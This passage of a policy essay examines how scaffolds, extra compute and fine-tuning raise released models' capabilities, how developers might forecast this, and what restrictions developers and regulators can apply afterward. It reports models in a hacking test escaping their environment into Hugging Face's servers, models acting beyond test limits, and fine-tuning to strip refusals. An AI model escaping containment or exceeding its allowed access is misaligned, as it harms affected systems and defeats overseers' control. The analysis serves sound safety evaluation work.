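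Scaffolds had a much larger effect on cost. Vats and Golev found up to fortyfold differences in tokens used per solved task. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under one scaffold and 2.6 million under another. This matters for misuse even if the score stays the same, because an attacker with a fixed budget can attempt twice as many targets when each success costs half as much. A threshold based only on what a model can do would not reflect this change.

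### Why the baseline matters

The same scaffold can have a large effect on one test and none on another. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Code with METR's own simple scaffold, ReAct, using Opus 4.5, the model that gained 36 points on CORE-Bench. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of resamples of the results, so the two were about equal. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex did no better than METR's other scaffold.

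METR points out that these products mostly serve people who check on the work, whereas in its tests the agent works unsupervised. The baselines also differed. METR compared Claude Code with a scaffold that already worked well with Opus 4.5, while the CORE-Bench result may partly reflect how badly the organisers' scaffold suited that model.

Some of the largest published gaps are therefore poor estimates of what third parties add. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites tests on a small set of software repairs in which GPT-5 scored 46% with a specialised scaffold and 12% with a general-purpose one. If a developer had tested with the specialised scaffold, third parties could not have added those 34 points after release.

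Developers often start with an advantage over third parties. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent research, reports that developers' own scores on a software-repair benchmark consistently beat the best open-source results. The difference was 2 to 4 percentage points for Claude and Gemini models of the same generation. The survey attributes it to better prompts, better selection among answers and more computing. This finding supports defenders of release testing, who argue that a developer's staff can get more out of a model than most outsiders can.

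The CORE-Bench result is consistent with this, because the scaffold that raised Opus 4.5's score to 77.8% (95.5% after the organisers corrected grading errors by hand) was Anthropic's own product. A developer that tested its model in its own best product would have seen the higher score before anyone outside did.

### When outsiders beat the developer

Poetiq, a small AI company, is a clear example of an outsider getting better results from a model than its developer did. In the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Poetiq built a scaffold that has a model propose a solution, checks it against the example grids and prompts the model to revise it if it fails. ARC Prize verified that this raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%.

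However, Google's best published system was stronger than the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for much longer, scored 45% at $77.16 per problem. Poetiq's system scored 9 points higher and cost $30.57 per problem, 60% less. A ten-point margin would have covered Poetiq's result only if it had been added to the Deep Think score rather than the Gemini 3 Pro score.

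Poetiq's method also transferred easily between models. Poetiq says it worked about as well on Claude Opus 4.5, at roughly $60 per task. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that it later reached 75% with GPT-5.2 without being adjusted for the new model, though not on the official private puzzles. A developer could run a portable scaffold like this on its next model before release.

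The larger jumps on ARC-AGI-3, in which agents have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, came from letting agents remember more. ARC Prize's standard scaffold lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with that scaffold, at a cost of $26,000. With a scaffold that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, Astra scored 99.9% for $19,000, even at a lower reasoning setting.

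OpenAI had seen the same effect in an earlier model. Its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with those two features on. OpenAI puts the average human tester at about 48%. Anyone using OpenAI's programming interface could choose the settings, so the gain required no research. An evaluator who left them off would have badly underestimated what an ordinary customer could do with the model.

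Third parties have had similar success with Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% with the standard scaffold, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model completed every level with Strands' open-source toolkit. The two scores may come from different sets of games, so the true gain could be smaller than 70 points, but it would have to be only a seventh of that to fit within a ten-point margin.

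Puzzles and games suit scaffolds unusually well because a program can check the answer at once. ARC Prize concludes that AI systems can reliably automate a task if the underlying model knows enough about the field and the task has a checkable result. Attacks on software often have such a result, but much laboratory work does not, so large scaffold gains on puzzles are a stronger reason to expect similar gains in cybersecurity than in biology.

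### More computing at run time

Extra computing usually brings diminishing returns. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as a model reasons for longer. When METR raised Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, the time horizon barely changed. Failed runs also tend to use more computing. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the median failed run wrote 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the median successful run by the same model and scaffold.

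The gains are larger when a user can pay for many attempts and check them automatically. In the AlphaCode research, a small model that generated a million candidate programs beat a model trained with 100 times as much compute that generated only a thousand. Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points, but the cost per task rose 38-fold.

One published cybersecurity score also rose with longer reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI changed Sol's score on ExploitBench, the test of working browser attacks, from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a reasoning setting that OpenAI doesn't sell for that model. If customers can't choose the setting, they don't benefit from the increase, but someone who stole the model's weights might.

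High cost protects against misuse for a limited time. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post, compares the cost of reaching 75% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles. OpenAI's o3-preview cost $200 per task, and Gemini 3 Pro cost 49 cents, about 400 times less. A developer that dismisses a dangerous result because it costs thousands of dollars in computing should expect a later model to produce it cheaply. That later model will need its own release test, but its developer may be a different company with a weaker policy.

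### Whether stronger models gain less

Many researchers expected scaffolds to matter less as models improved, because a strong model can plan and correct itself without help. This has mostly happened in software repair. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 13.6 points higher with the OpenHands scaffold than with the minimal scaffold, while its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 5.5 points higher. Hu and colleagues tested another scaffold, OpenCode, on SWE-bench Pro, and its advantage fell from about 6 points with an older Qwen model to 2.7 with the newest. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites results from a separate benchmark, Harness-Bench, where weaker models were also more sensitive to the scaffold.

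The pattern reversed on longer and less predictable work. When Hu and colleagues asked models to build whole programs, only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode, and weaker models did not gain more from it than stronger ones. They suggest that a model must reach a certain level before it can make good use of a complex scaffold. They also suspect that developers have trained recent models specifically for software repair, which would reduce the benefit of a scaffold on that task without making scaffolds less useful in general.

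Starace found the same split within Anthropic's models on GAIA. On the easier tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for the small model Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, the largest. On the harder tasks, it was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 69.8% and 92.3% depending on the scaffold, while the Chinese model GLM-5.1's score varied by less than one point.

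Starace's baseline scaffold had different web tools from the other two, so the 28-point gap for Opus 4.7 does not come purely from how the scaffold organises the work. Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, which may have increased the scaffold's contribution. The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a fault in Anthropic's interface, and falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures.

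Even so, strong models still gain a lot from scaffolds in the tests that most resemble a serious attack. Planning an intrusion into an unfamiliar network is long and unpredictable work, unlike making a small repair to a few files. A developer that reduced its margin because scaffolds were adding less on a familiar coding benchmark would be relying on the wrong test.

### Fine-tuning and data left out of training

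Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find the limit of what outsiders could get from an open-weight model. It imitated an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). OpenAI fine-tuned copies of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests and to do as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity. It then compared these copies with o3, a hosted OpenAI model below the High threshold in both fields.

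Fine-tuning raised the biology scores substantially. On one long-form test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned copy beat the human expert baseline. On OpenAI's four internal biology tests, the copy beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, an independent non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight competitor, with web browsing. It did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

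Most of the biology improvement came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. Release testers already do both for hosted models, so a careful test would have shown most of the gain without specialised training.

The cybersecurity results barely changed. The original model did not refuse the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Its mistakes were mostly general, such as losing track of time and giving up early. Other methods, including choosing the best of several actions at each step, added no more than four points. By extrapolation, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker can make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would probably attract attention on a live system. In realistic simulated networks, every version of the model scored zero without hints.

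OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. This is good evidence about fine-tuning with 2025 techniques but weaker evidence about composition, because Wallace and colleagues gave the model only simple tools and scaffolds. They say that specialist security software, combinations with other models and more elaborate scaffolds could bring further gains. They also warn that a series of open-weight releases could together reach the High or Critical level even if each added only a little risk.

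The gains from fine-tuning and scaffolds can also overlap. *Finding the Right Fit* cites experiments in which further training improved a model by 0.6 points in its own developer's scaffold and by 22.6 points in Codex. Much of the larger gain probably came from learning to use an unfamiliar scaffold. A third party that fine-tunes a model for its own product may get a similar jump, which the developer would not see when testing the model in a familiar scaffold.

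The gpt-oss study also offers limited evidence on whether outsiders can restore knowledge that a developer leaves out. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from the training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues removed refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model trained without this reduction, and then compared the two. They did about equally well in biology, so halving the data had no visible effect.

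OpenAI took this as a sign that attackers might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. It did not try adding the missing documents back, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that doing so might help. Removing half of some datasets made no difference, but that comparison cannot show what would happen if a developer removed a subject entirely. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025), which Wallace and colleagues cite, is more optimistic and concludes that filtering can build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. Even if fine-tuning fails to restore the knowledge, a third party can supply it through retrieval. Filtering then protects only to the extent that the documents are hard to find or the model cannot use them.

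### Testing forecasts against later results

In a direct test of forecasting, the developer would predict on release day how high third parties could push the model's score within, say, six months, and someone would later check the prediction. Anthropic's former policy required informal forecasts of this kind, so comparing them with later results would be valuable. The published tests described here are narrower.

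METR checked one of its own predictions. After evaluating GPT-5, it judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves. When OpenAI produced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the existing trend, and kept its judgement. The uncertainty range ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so METR might have missed a fairly large departure from the trend. The prediction also concerned what OpenAI would do to its own models, and OpenAI had told METR about changes that it would never have to disclose when an outsider builds a scaffold.

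Starace filed predictions about scaffolds before collecting the data. The general prediction, that at least one model would show a gap of ten points or more, was correct. The specific predictions were much less accurate. Starace expected the strongest models to gain least, but on the harder tasks the strongest Anthropic model gained most. A scaffold with separate planning and reviewing roles helped on those tasks as predicted, but the benefit was clear only for Anthropic's models. Starace also predicted that planning in advance would help with reading files, but it did so in only one of ten comparisons, and that result disappeared after Starace removed the faulty runs.

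Ndzomga (2026), cited by Starace, found that across 33 scaffolds and eight benchmarks, predictions of a model's exact score became less accurate when the scaffold changed, but the ranking of models stayed stable. A developer can therefore expect its most capable model to remain the most capable after third parties have improved all its models. But to forecast whether a model will cross a capability threshold, the developer has to predict the score itself.

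The gain on one model does not reliably predict the gain on its successor. On CORE-Bench, replacing the organisers' scaffold with Claude Code added 13 points to Claude Sonnet 4's score and 18 to Sonnet 4.5's. A margin set 5 points above the first gain would have covered the second. The same method would have failed badly for the Opus models, because Claude Code scored 9 points below the organisers' scaffold with Opus 4.1 and 36 points above it with Opus 4.5.

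That reversal fits Hu and colleagues' suggestion that a model needs a certain level of ability to exploit a complex scaffold. If so, gains can look smooth across many models and tests but arrive suddenly for one model on one test. An unchanged scaffold may be nearly useless for years and then become powerful with the next model release. The practical defence is to run every strong existing scaffold on each new model, including those that did nothing for the last one.

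Some gains have appeared within days and others after years. Scores for Gemini 3 Pro were public by 18 November 2025, and Poetiq announced its result on 20 November. No schedule of periodic reviews would have caught this gain in time, but a release test could have, because other teams had already published scaffolds that propose and check answers to these puzzles. The survey by Davidson and colleagues includes major improvements to GPT-3 that researchers published in 2021 and 2022, up to two years after the paper that introduced the model. These improvements depended on techniques that GPT-3's testers did not have in 2020.

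How quickly a gain appears roughly indicates which safeguard would have worked. A gain that appears within days usually comes from a method that already existed, so the developer could have tested the model with that method before release. A gain that takes a year is more likely to need a new idea, and the developer has a better chance of catching it by testing the model again after release.

Developers could start a proper record of forecasts with little effort. With each release, a company would publish the range in which it expected the best public combination of the model and third-party additions to score six months later, using harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. If it considered each range 80% likely to be right, about eight in ten scores should fall within their ranges. A company whose models kept scoring above the range would have to widen its margins, and regulators could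 use the measured error rate to justify requiring this.

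## What can still be done after a combination proves dangerous

Suppose a developer finds a new scaffold in its monthly search, and tests show that a model released months earlier now crosses a threshold with it. Who can act on that result depends mainly on who controls the computers the model runs on. Defenders of re-evaluation and monitoring assume that a developer can still correct a release, but those who favor strict testing beforehand doubt this, especially for open-weight models.

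### The available responses

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts a developer's options into five groups: restricting particular users, limiting how often people send requests, filtering or removing capabilities, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting the model down. Two other responses, warning the people who defend likely targets and patching the systems at risk, require no change to the model or access to it.

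One of their invented cases describes composition without using the term. A company raises the number of requests customers can send per hour, and autonomous agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour become usable. Start-ups package the agents for ordinary customers. Journalists then discover that someone is using the agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it approved in advance, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the attackers.

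Request limits work well against scaffolds because a scaffold sends far more requests than a person does. If an attack takes 600 requests, a cap of 60 an hour per account stretches it to ten hours, while a programmer who asks occasional questions never reaches it. An attacker with twenty stolen accounts could still finish in half an hour.

Cutting tool connections has limited effect because a developer can switch off its own web search or code runner but not the tools in a customer's scaffold.

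| Response | Developer's interface | Partner's cloud platform | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a use or add a filter | Developer | Developer or host, depending on the contract | Only the person running the copy |
| Restrict a feature or tool | Developer, for features it supplies | Host, for features it supplies | Only the person running the copy |
| Suspend a customer | Developer | Host, or developer if the contract allows | Nobody, though a host can stop renting out computers |
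| Withdraw the model | Developer | Developer and host | Developer can stop distributing it, but existing copies still work |
| Warn defenders | Anyone who knows of the danger | Anyone who knows of the danger | Anyone who knows of the danger |
| Patch systems at risk | Software makers and system operators | Software makers and system operators | Software makers and system operators |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) proposes that companies that rent out computers suspend access when a model is spreading out of human control. Suspending access would also stop an attacker who runs a downloaded model on rented computers, but only if the company knew what was running on them.

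### Preparing to act quickly

O'Brien and colleagues separate containing an incident from fixing its cause. If someone is using a model to design a pathogen, the developer can contain the incident by closing the account. Once the design has circulated, containment has failed. The developer can still change the model so that it no longer gives such help, but must then test whether the change works and whether it has caused new problems.

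How quickly a developer can act depends on what it has settled beforehand. In another hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a security team shuts down a model early in the morning while the chief executive is asleep, because the company's written plan gives the team that authority. They also advise developers to write exceptions into contracts that guarantee a service will stay available, and to arrange replacements for customers who can't safely lose it. Otherwise, those guarantees become a reason to keep a dangerous model running.

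Shutting down a model gets harder as more people build on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers depended on either. A dangerous scaffold may appear a year after release, when hospitals and banks have built the model into their software. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend acting on weak evidence when the response is mild, such as adding a filter, and requiring much stronger evidence before a shutdown.

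Later papers mostly repeat the call for preparation. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists new integrations and later performance gains among the reasons developers need such measures. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that existing incident-response models don't fit the particular risks of frontier AI. It calls for tested playbooks that tell developers, deployers and regulators when to freeze fine-tuning, revoke access or return to an earlier version of a model.

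There is little evidence about which responses work. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, collected 9,705 reports of AI incidents and classified the responses in 6,893 of them. They recorded the responses described in the press but did not check whether anyone carried them out or whether they reduced the harm.

Companies also publish few details of their response plans. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 50% for its incident procedures because, in version 2.2 of its policy, the company promised to develop procedures but didn't describe existing ones. OpenAI says it has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and teams that contain incidents, but its public framework doesn't specify which findings would lead to which restrictions, or how quickly.

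### Who can order a restriction

Under Measure 4.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory may develop, supply or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards and assess the risks again. The duty also applies when the signatory can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. A sharp rise in a three-day automated test could therefore be enough to require action before the full evaluation ends. However, the measure sets no deadline, and the signatory makes the judgement itself.

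The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can act if the developer does not. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also ask for safeguards if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers in that dialogue legally binding.

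These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, along with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission calls its existing technical dialogues with companies the "first tool of choice". Such dialogues suit a disagreement about test methods better than a case where attackers already have a scaffold. Article 93 also concerns the model's provider, so it gives the office no direct power over an independent programmer who publishes a scaffold.

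The US government has already forced a withdrawal, using export controls rather than a law written for AI. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the office of Representative Ted Lieu, describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. None of these powers can withdraw or shut down a copy of a model on a private computer.

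### What developers have changed after release

The best-documented withdrawal is Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic released the models on 9 June. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

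Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension, with a new filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless programming requests more often. A blocked request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer. Anthropic restored its own services first and promised to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible.

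The case shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, but also that a blunt order to do so can disrupt many users. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow technique. In its later tests, several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws, which supported the objection. The company therefore proposed scoring such techniques on how much ability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack and how easy they are to obtain. The same criteria would work for scaffolds, and a powerful, free scaffold would score as high-risk on all four.

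Other changes have been much slower. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. The gap lasted about eleven months, even though Anthropic completely controlled that part of the service.

A developer can also lower a risk rating. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI rated GPT-5 high-risk for biology in summer 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers. OpenAI suspended the accounts involved.

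In July 2026, OpenAI restricted an unreleased model after the Hugging Face incident, in which models taking a hacking test broke out of their test environment. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they entered Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out two days later. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and closed it to researchers. The incident arose from a test OpenAI ran with the models' refusals reduced, rather than from anything a customer had built.

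Two cases come closer to composition by third parties. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had seen its models act beyond the limits of their tests, because of how the testers' set-ups and controls combined with the models' growing abilities. These were evaluations rather than products. In August 2025, the security company XBOW connected GPT-5 to its automated hacking platform. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (Ziegler, 2025) reports that the platform's performance more than doubled, although OpenAI had found GPT-5's cyber abilities comparable to those of earlier models. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it describes the kind of gain that release tests can miss.

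OpenAI did become more cautious about cybersecurity, but with later models. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that the company's models went from scoring 27% on hacking challenges with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, which it did at launch as a precaution. OpenAI doesn't attribute either step to XBOW's result.

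Developers have banned accounts over dangerous scaffolds, as Anthropic did with the espionage campaign built around Claude Code. But there is no documented case from 2025 or 2026 of a developer changing a released model's safeguards, general access or risk rating because a third party's combination had taken it over a capability threshold. Such cases may be rare, or developers may make the change without giving the reason. Nobody has shown in practice how quickly a developer would respond.

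### A free scaffold under three forms of access

An invented case, continuing the example of the ten-step tasks, can at least show where delays would arise. On 1 February, someone publishes a free scaffold that raises a released model's score from 35% to 60%, past the 55% level of concern. The model has no extra safeguards because it scored below the 45% alarm level before release. The 55% threshold resembles the second of OpenAI's three cyber tiers, which includes automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

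The developer finds the scaffold in its monthly search on 1 March and finishes a quick test on 4 March, 31 days after publication. By then, 2,000 of its 1 million customers use the scaffold, including 20 who use it for attacks.

The developer can respond in four ways on its own interface, either immediately or within weeks. If investigators can identify eight of the 20 attackers, banning them harms almost nobody else but leaves 12 active. Blocking requests that resemble the scaffold's stops all 20 until they rewrite the scaffold, but also cuts off 1,980 legitimate users. A filter that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly interrupts 1% of other customers stops 18 attackers and disrupts about 10,000 other people. Withdrawing the model cuts off all the attackers and all legitimate users.

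The most sensible first step is for the developer to block the scaffold on 4 March for everyone except security teams it has already vetted. If a good filter takes 19 days, the same length of time that Fable was offline, it can replace the block on 23 March. If the full evaluation shows that the quick test was wrong, the developer can lift the restrictions, and legitimate users will have lost a few weeks of use. These measures can't recover data that attackers stole in February.

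A cloud partner adds another delay. If it takes ten days to apply the developer's restrictions, attackers who lose access on 4 March can open accounts with the partner and continue until 14 March. A contract requiring the partner to act within a day would cut the delay by nine days, so conditions on partners can help even though they don't affect the scaffold's author.

If the weights are public, taking down the download page on 4 March doesn't remove the copies attackers already have. The developer can still run the scaffold against widely used software, report the flaws it finds to the software's makers and warn the operators. If the makers need 30 days to prepare fixes, the first ones arrive on 3 April, and many operators will install them later. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and researchers have turned Firefox fixes into working attacks.

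The table compares the five answers. Days count from the scaffold's publication, and the monitoring row assumes a weekly search instead of a monthly one.

| Answer | Developer's interface | Partner's cloud platform | Downloadable weights | False alarms and lost benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger testing, with the alarm at 29% | Prevents much of the harm, with safeguards from release | Same, if the partner applies the safeguards | Prevents it only if the developer withholds the weights | Restricts every model scoring 29–45%, even if no such scaffold ever appears |
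| Re-evaluation | Detects and limits by day 31 with monthly quick tests, or day 150 with six-monthly full ones | Detects by day 31, limits by day 41 | Detects by day 31, but can only prompt warnings and patches | Regular testing of every model, and temporary blocks after misleading scores |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Finds the scaffold by day 7; a quick test allows limits by day 10 | Limits by day 20 | Warnings by day 10, first patches by day 40 | Many harmless scaffolds to test, and less privacy if staff inspect accounts |
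| Conditions on partners | Does not prevent or detect; gives a clear right to suspend customers | Cuts the partner's delay from ten days to one | Almost no effect | Identity checks and waiting for legitimate customers |
| Assessing systems, companies or society's defences | Misses a free scaffold with no seller; patches limit harm about 30 days after detection | Same | Same, and patching is the main remedy left | Testing costs for honest product makers, and disruption from urgent repairs |

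For hosted models, the fastest arrangement combines a weekly search, a quick test, authority to act on the result and a strict contract with each partner. It cuts the time attackers have from 31 days to 10 on the developer's interface, and from 41 to 11 on the partner's platform. Most of that reduction would be lost if the scaffold were private, because the search wouldn't find it. For downloadable weights, only a decision before release can prevent the harm. Limiting the harm after release depends on how quickly other people repair their systems.

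### Weights that nobody can recall

The case for a stricter test before publishing weights is that the developer can't tighten the model's safeguards later. The safety margin therefore has to cover everything that anyone adds to the model while copies are still useful. If scaffolds eventually repair three quarters of the errors in the ten-step tasks, the alarm for a published model should be set at 7%, while retesting every six months might justify 45% for a hosted one.

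A developer that withholds model weights unnecessarily can still publish them later, but it can't recall them once they are public. As one possible safeguard, Measure 5.1 of the European Code lists keeping weights private at first and widening access as monitoring results come in. The Code's duty to protect weights from theft ends once the developer publishes them.

But the delay also causes problems, including for defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it first tried leading hosted models. Their safeguards blocked the analysis of the attacker's software, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The company then completed the work by running the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI.

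Users benefit from being able to run a model independently of its developer. Fable's customers lost access on a Friday evening because of a dispute they had no part in, but nobody could have switched off Hugging Face's copy of GLM-5.2 during its investigation. Meta also says that publishing weights lets outsiders inspect a model's capabilities, which can reveal dangers the developer missed.

Still, the Hugging Face case is only one incident, and it also supports improving vetted access. A hosted model with fewer restrictions might have done the same work if the company had enrolled beforehand, and a developer could offer emergency approval to organisations under attack. Unrestricted models also help attackers, who don't have to wait for approval.

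The test's strictness should depend on what is already public. Kimi K2.7 could reproduce everything in the report that led to Fable's suspension, so keeping another model with only those abilities private would have protected very little. The Code similarly exempts a model from its security duties if a more capable one is already available for download. The strictest test should therefore apply to the first model that would make a dangerous ability available to everyone.

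Comparing each model only with the last one published would miss small risks that add up over a series of releases. A test for open weights could avoid this by using a fixed baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, uses the tools available in 2021.

Helping defenders is also a much weaker reason for a developer to accept an irreversible risk in biology, where there is no equivalent of a quick software patch.
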